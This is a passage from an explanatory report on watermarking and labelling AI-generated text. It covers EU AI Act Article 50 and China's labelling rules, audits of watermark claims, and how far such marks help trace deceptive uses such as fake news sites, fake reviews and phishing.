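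Keeping the watermark key secret makes forgery harder, but readers and platforms must rely on the provider to run the test. If the provider publishes the key, anyone can test a text, including a deceiver checking whether an edited draft still carries the watermark.

None of this applies to text that was never watermarked. Both kinds of watermark are added when the next token is chosen. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls that step and can leave the watermark out. Such models are only months behind the best closed ones.

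### Marking rules in the European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains two duties that affect text. Its second paragraph requires providers, the organisations that put generative AI systems on the market, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, so that software can identify them as AI-generated. The marking methods must be robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

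The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Its first draft would have given them until February 2027, according to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The duty has covered all systems only since December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

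The fourth paragraph applies to deployers, meaning people and organisations that use AI systems in their work. They must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty took effect in August. According to Usercentrics, a company that sells privacy software, it doesn't cover text that a person has reviewed if someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that reviews AI-generated articles and takes editorial responsibility for them therefore doesn't have to label them.

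Breaking either rule can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. Nobody has to label content from before the rules applied.

The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 on how companies can comply. One section covers how providers should mark content, including text, and the other covers labelling by deployers. The code is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). Another firm, Reed Smith, reports that the code has since received a formal finding of adequacy.

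Outsiders have some ways to check whether a provider really uses a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, describes a test for green and red lists that needs no key. The auditors repeatedly prompt the model to choose between the same words, varying both the immediately preceding words and the earlier text. If certain immediate contexts always make a word less likely, whatever came earlier, the provider may be using a watermark. The test can miss a watermark that depends on more of the preceding words than the auditors control, and it can mistake a model's ordinary word patterns for a watermark. *Watermarking* proposes a provider-side audit that separately limits how often the test may wrongly identify a text as the provider's and how often it may miss one that is.

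### China's labelling rules

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and bind more people than the EU's rules do. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Companies that generate content for the public must add a visible label in specified cases. For text, the label can be a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. Companies must also put a hidden label identifying the provider in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

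Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that is, or appears to be, AI-generated. Users who post such content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label. A customer can ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. The record is similar to the provider logs described above, but it identifies the recipient and need not contain the text.

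For text, the hidden label, like a signed record, disappears when someone copies the words, and the visible notice is even easier to delete. Once both are gone, the rules depend on the user's honesty or on the platform's ability to recognise machine-written text.

### Whether marks reach deceivers

A watermark could have helped most in a case like DC Weekly, which published thousands of long articles and used a commercial model whose operator could have marked every one. A checker with the key might have traced the site to OpenAI within days of its switch to GPT-3, without waiting for somebody to notice the stray notes in the text. OpenAI could then have closed the account. The owners could still have moved to an open model, but they would have lost some time and convenience.

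Fake reviews are harder to identify this way, because honest customers who use a chatbot leave the same watermark as paid reviewers who use one. A platform could use watermarks to find accounts that post only machine-written praise, then examine their purchases and behaviour. The EU's duty to label text covers matters of public interest and would rarely apply to a restaurant review, so the platform would depend on the mark added by the model's provider.

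A phishing email is not published, so it falls outside that duty too. A mail filter could look for the provider's mark, but it could hardly block every message that a chatbot had helped to write. The provider's log is more promising, because if a bank reported a phishing email, the provider could search the log for the account that produced it and for other emails from the same campaign. This would not have worked for the Braunschweig emails, because the researchers ran open models themselves.

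The laws have a similar gap. The AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover Article 50, so a developer who releases an open-source system in the EU must still provide for marking. But a criminal who downloads it and turns the marking off is already breaking more serious laws, so the marking rule is unlikely to deter them. Most people who leave the marks in place will be honest users, so a marked text may well be less suspicious than an unmarked one from an unknown source.

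Watermarking strengthens the 2019 argument against publishing models. A developer that runs its own model, as OpenAI did from GPT-3 onwards, can watermark every text the model generates and keep a searchable log. It loses both abilities when it publishes the model. Grover's developers expected publication to help defenders recognise machine-written text, but it also removes the most reliable ways to trace a text to its source.
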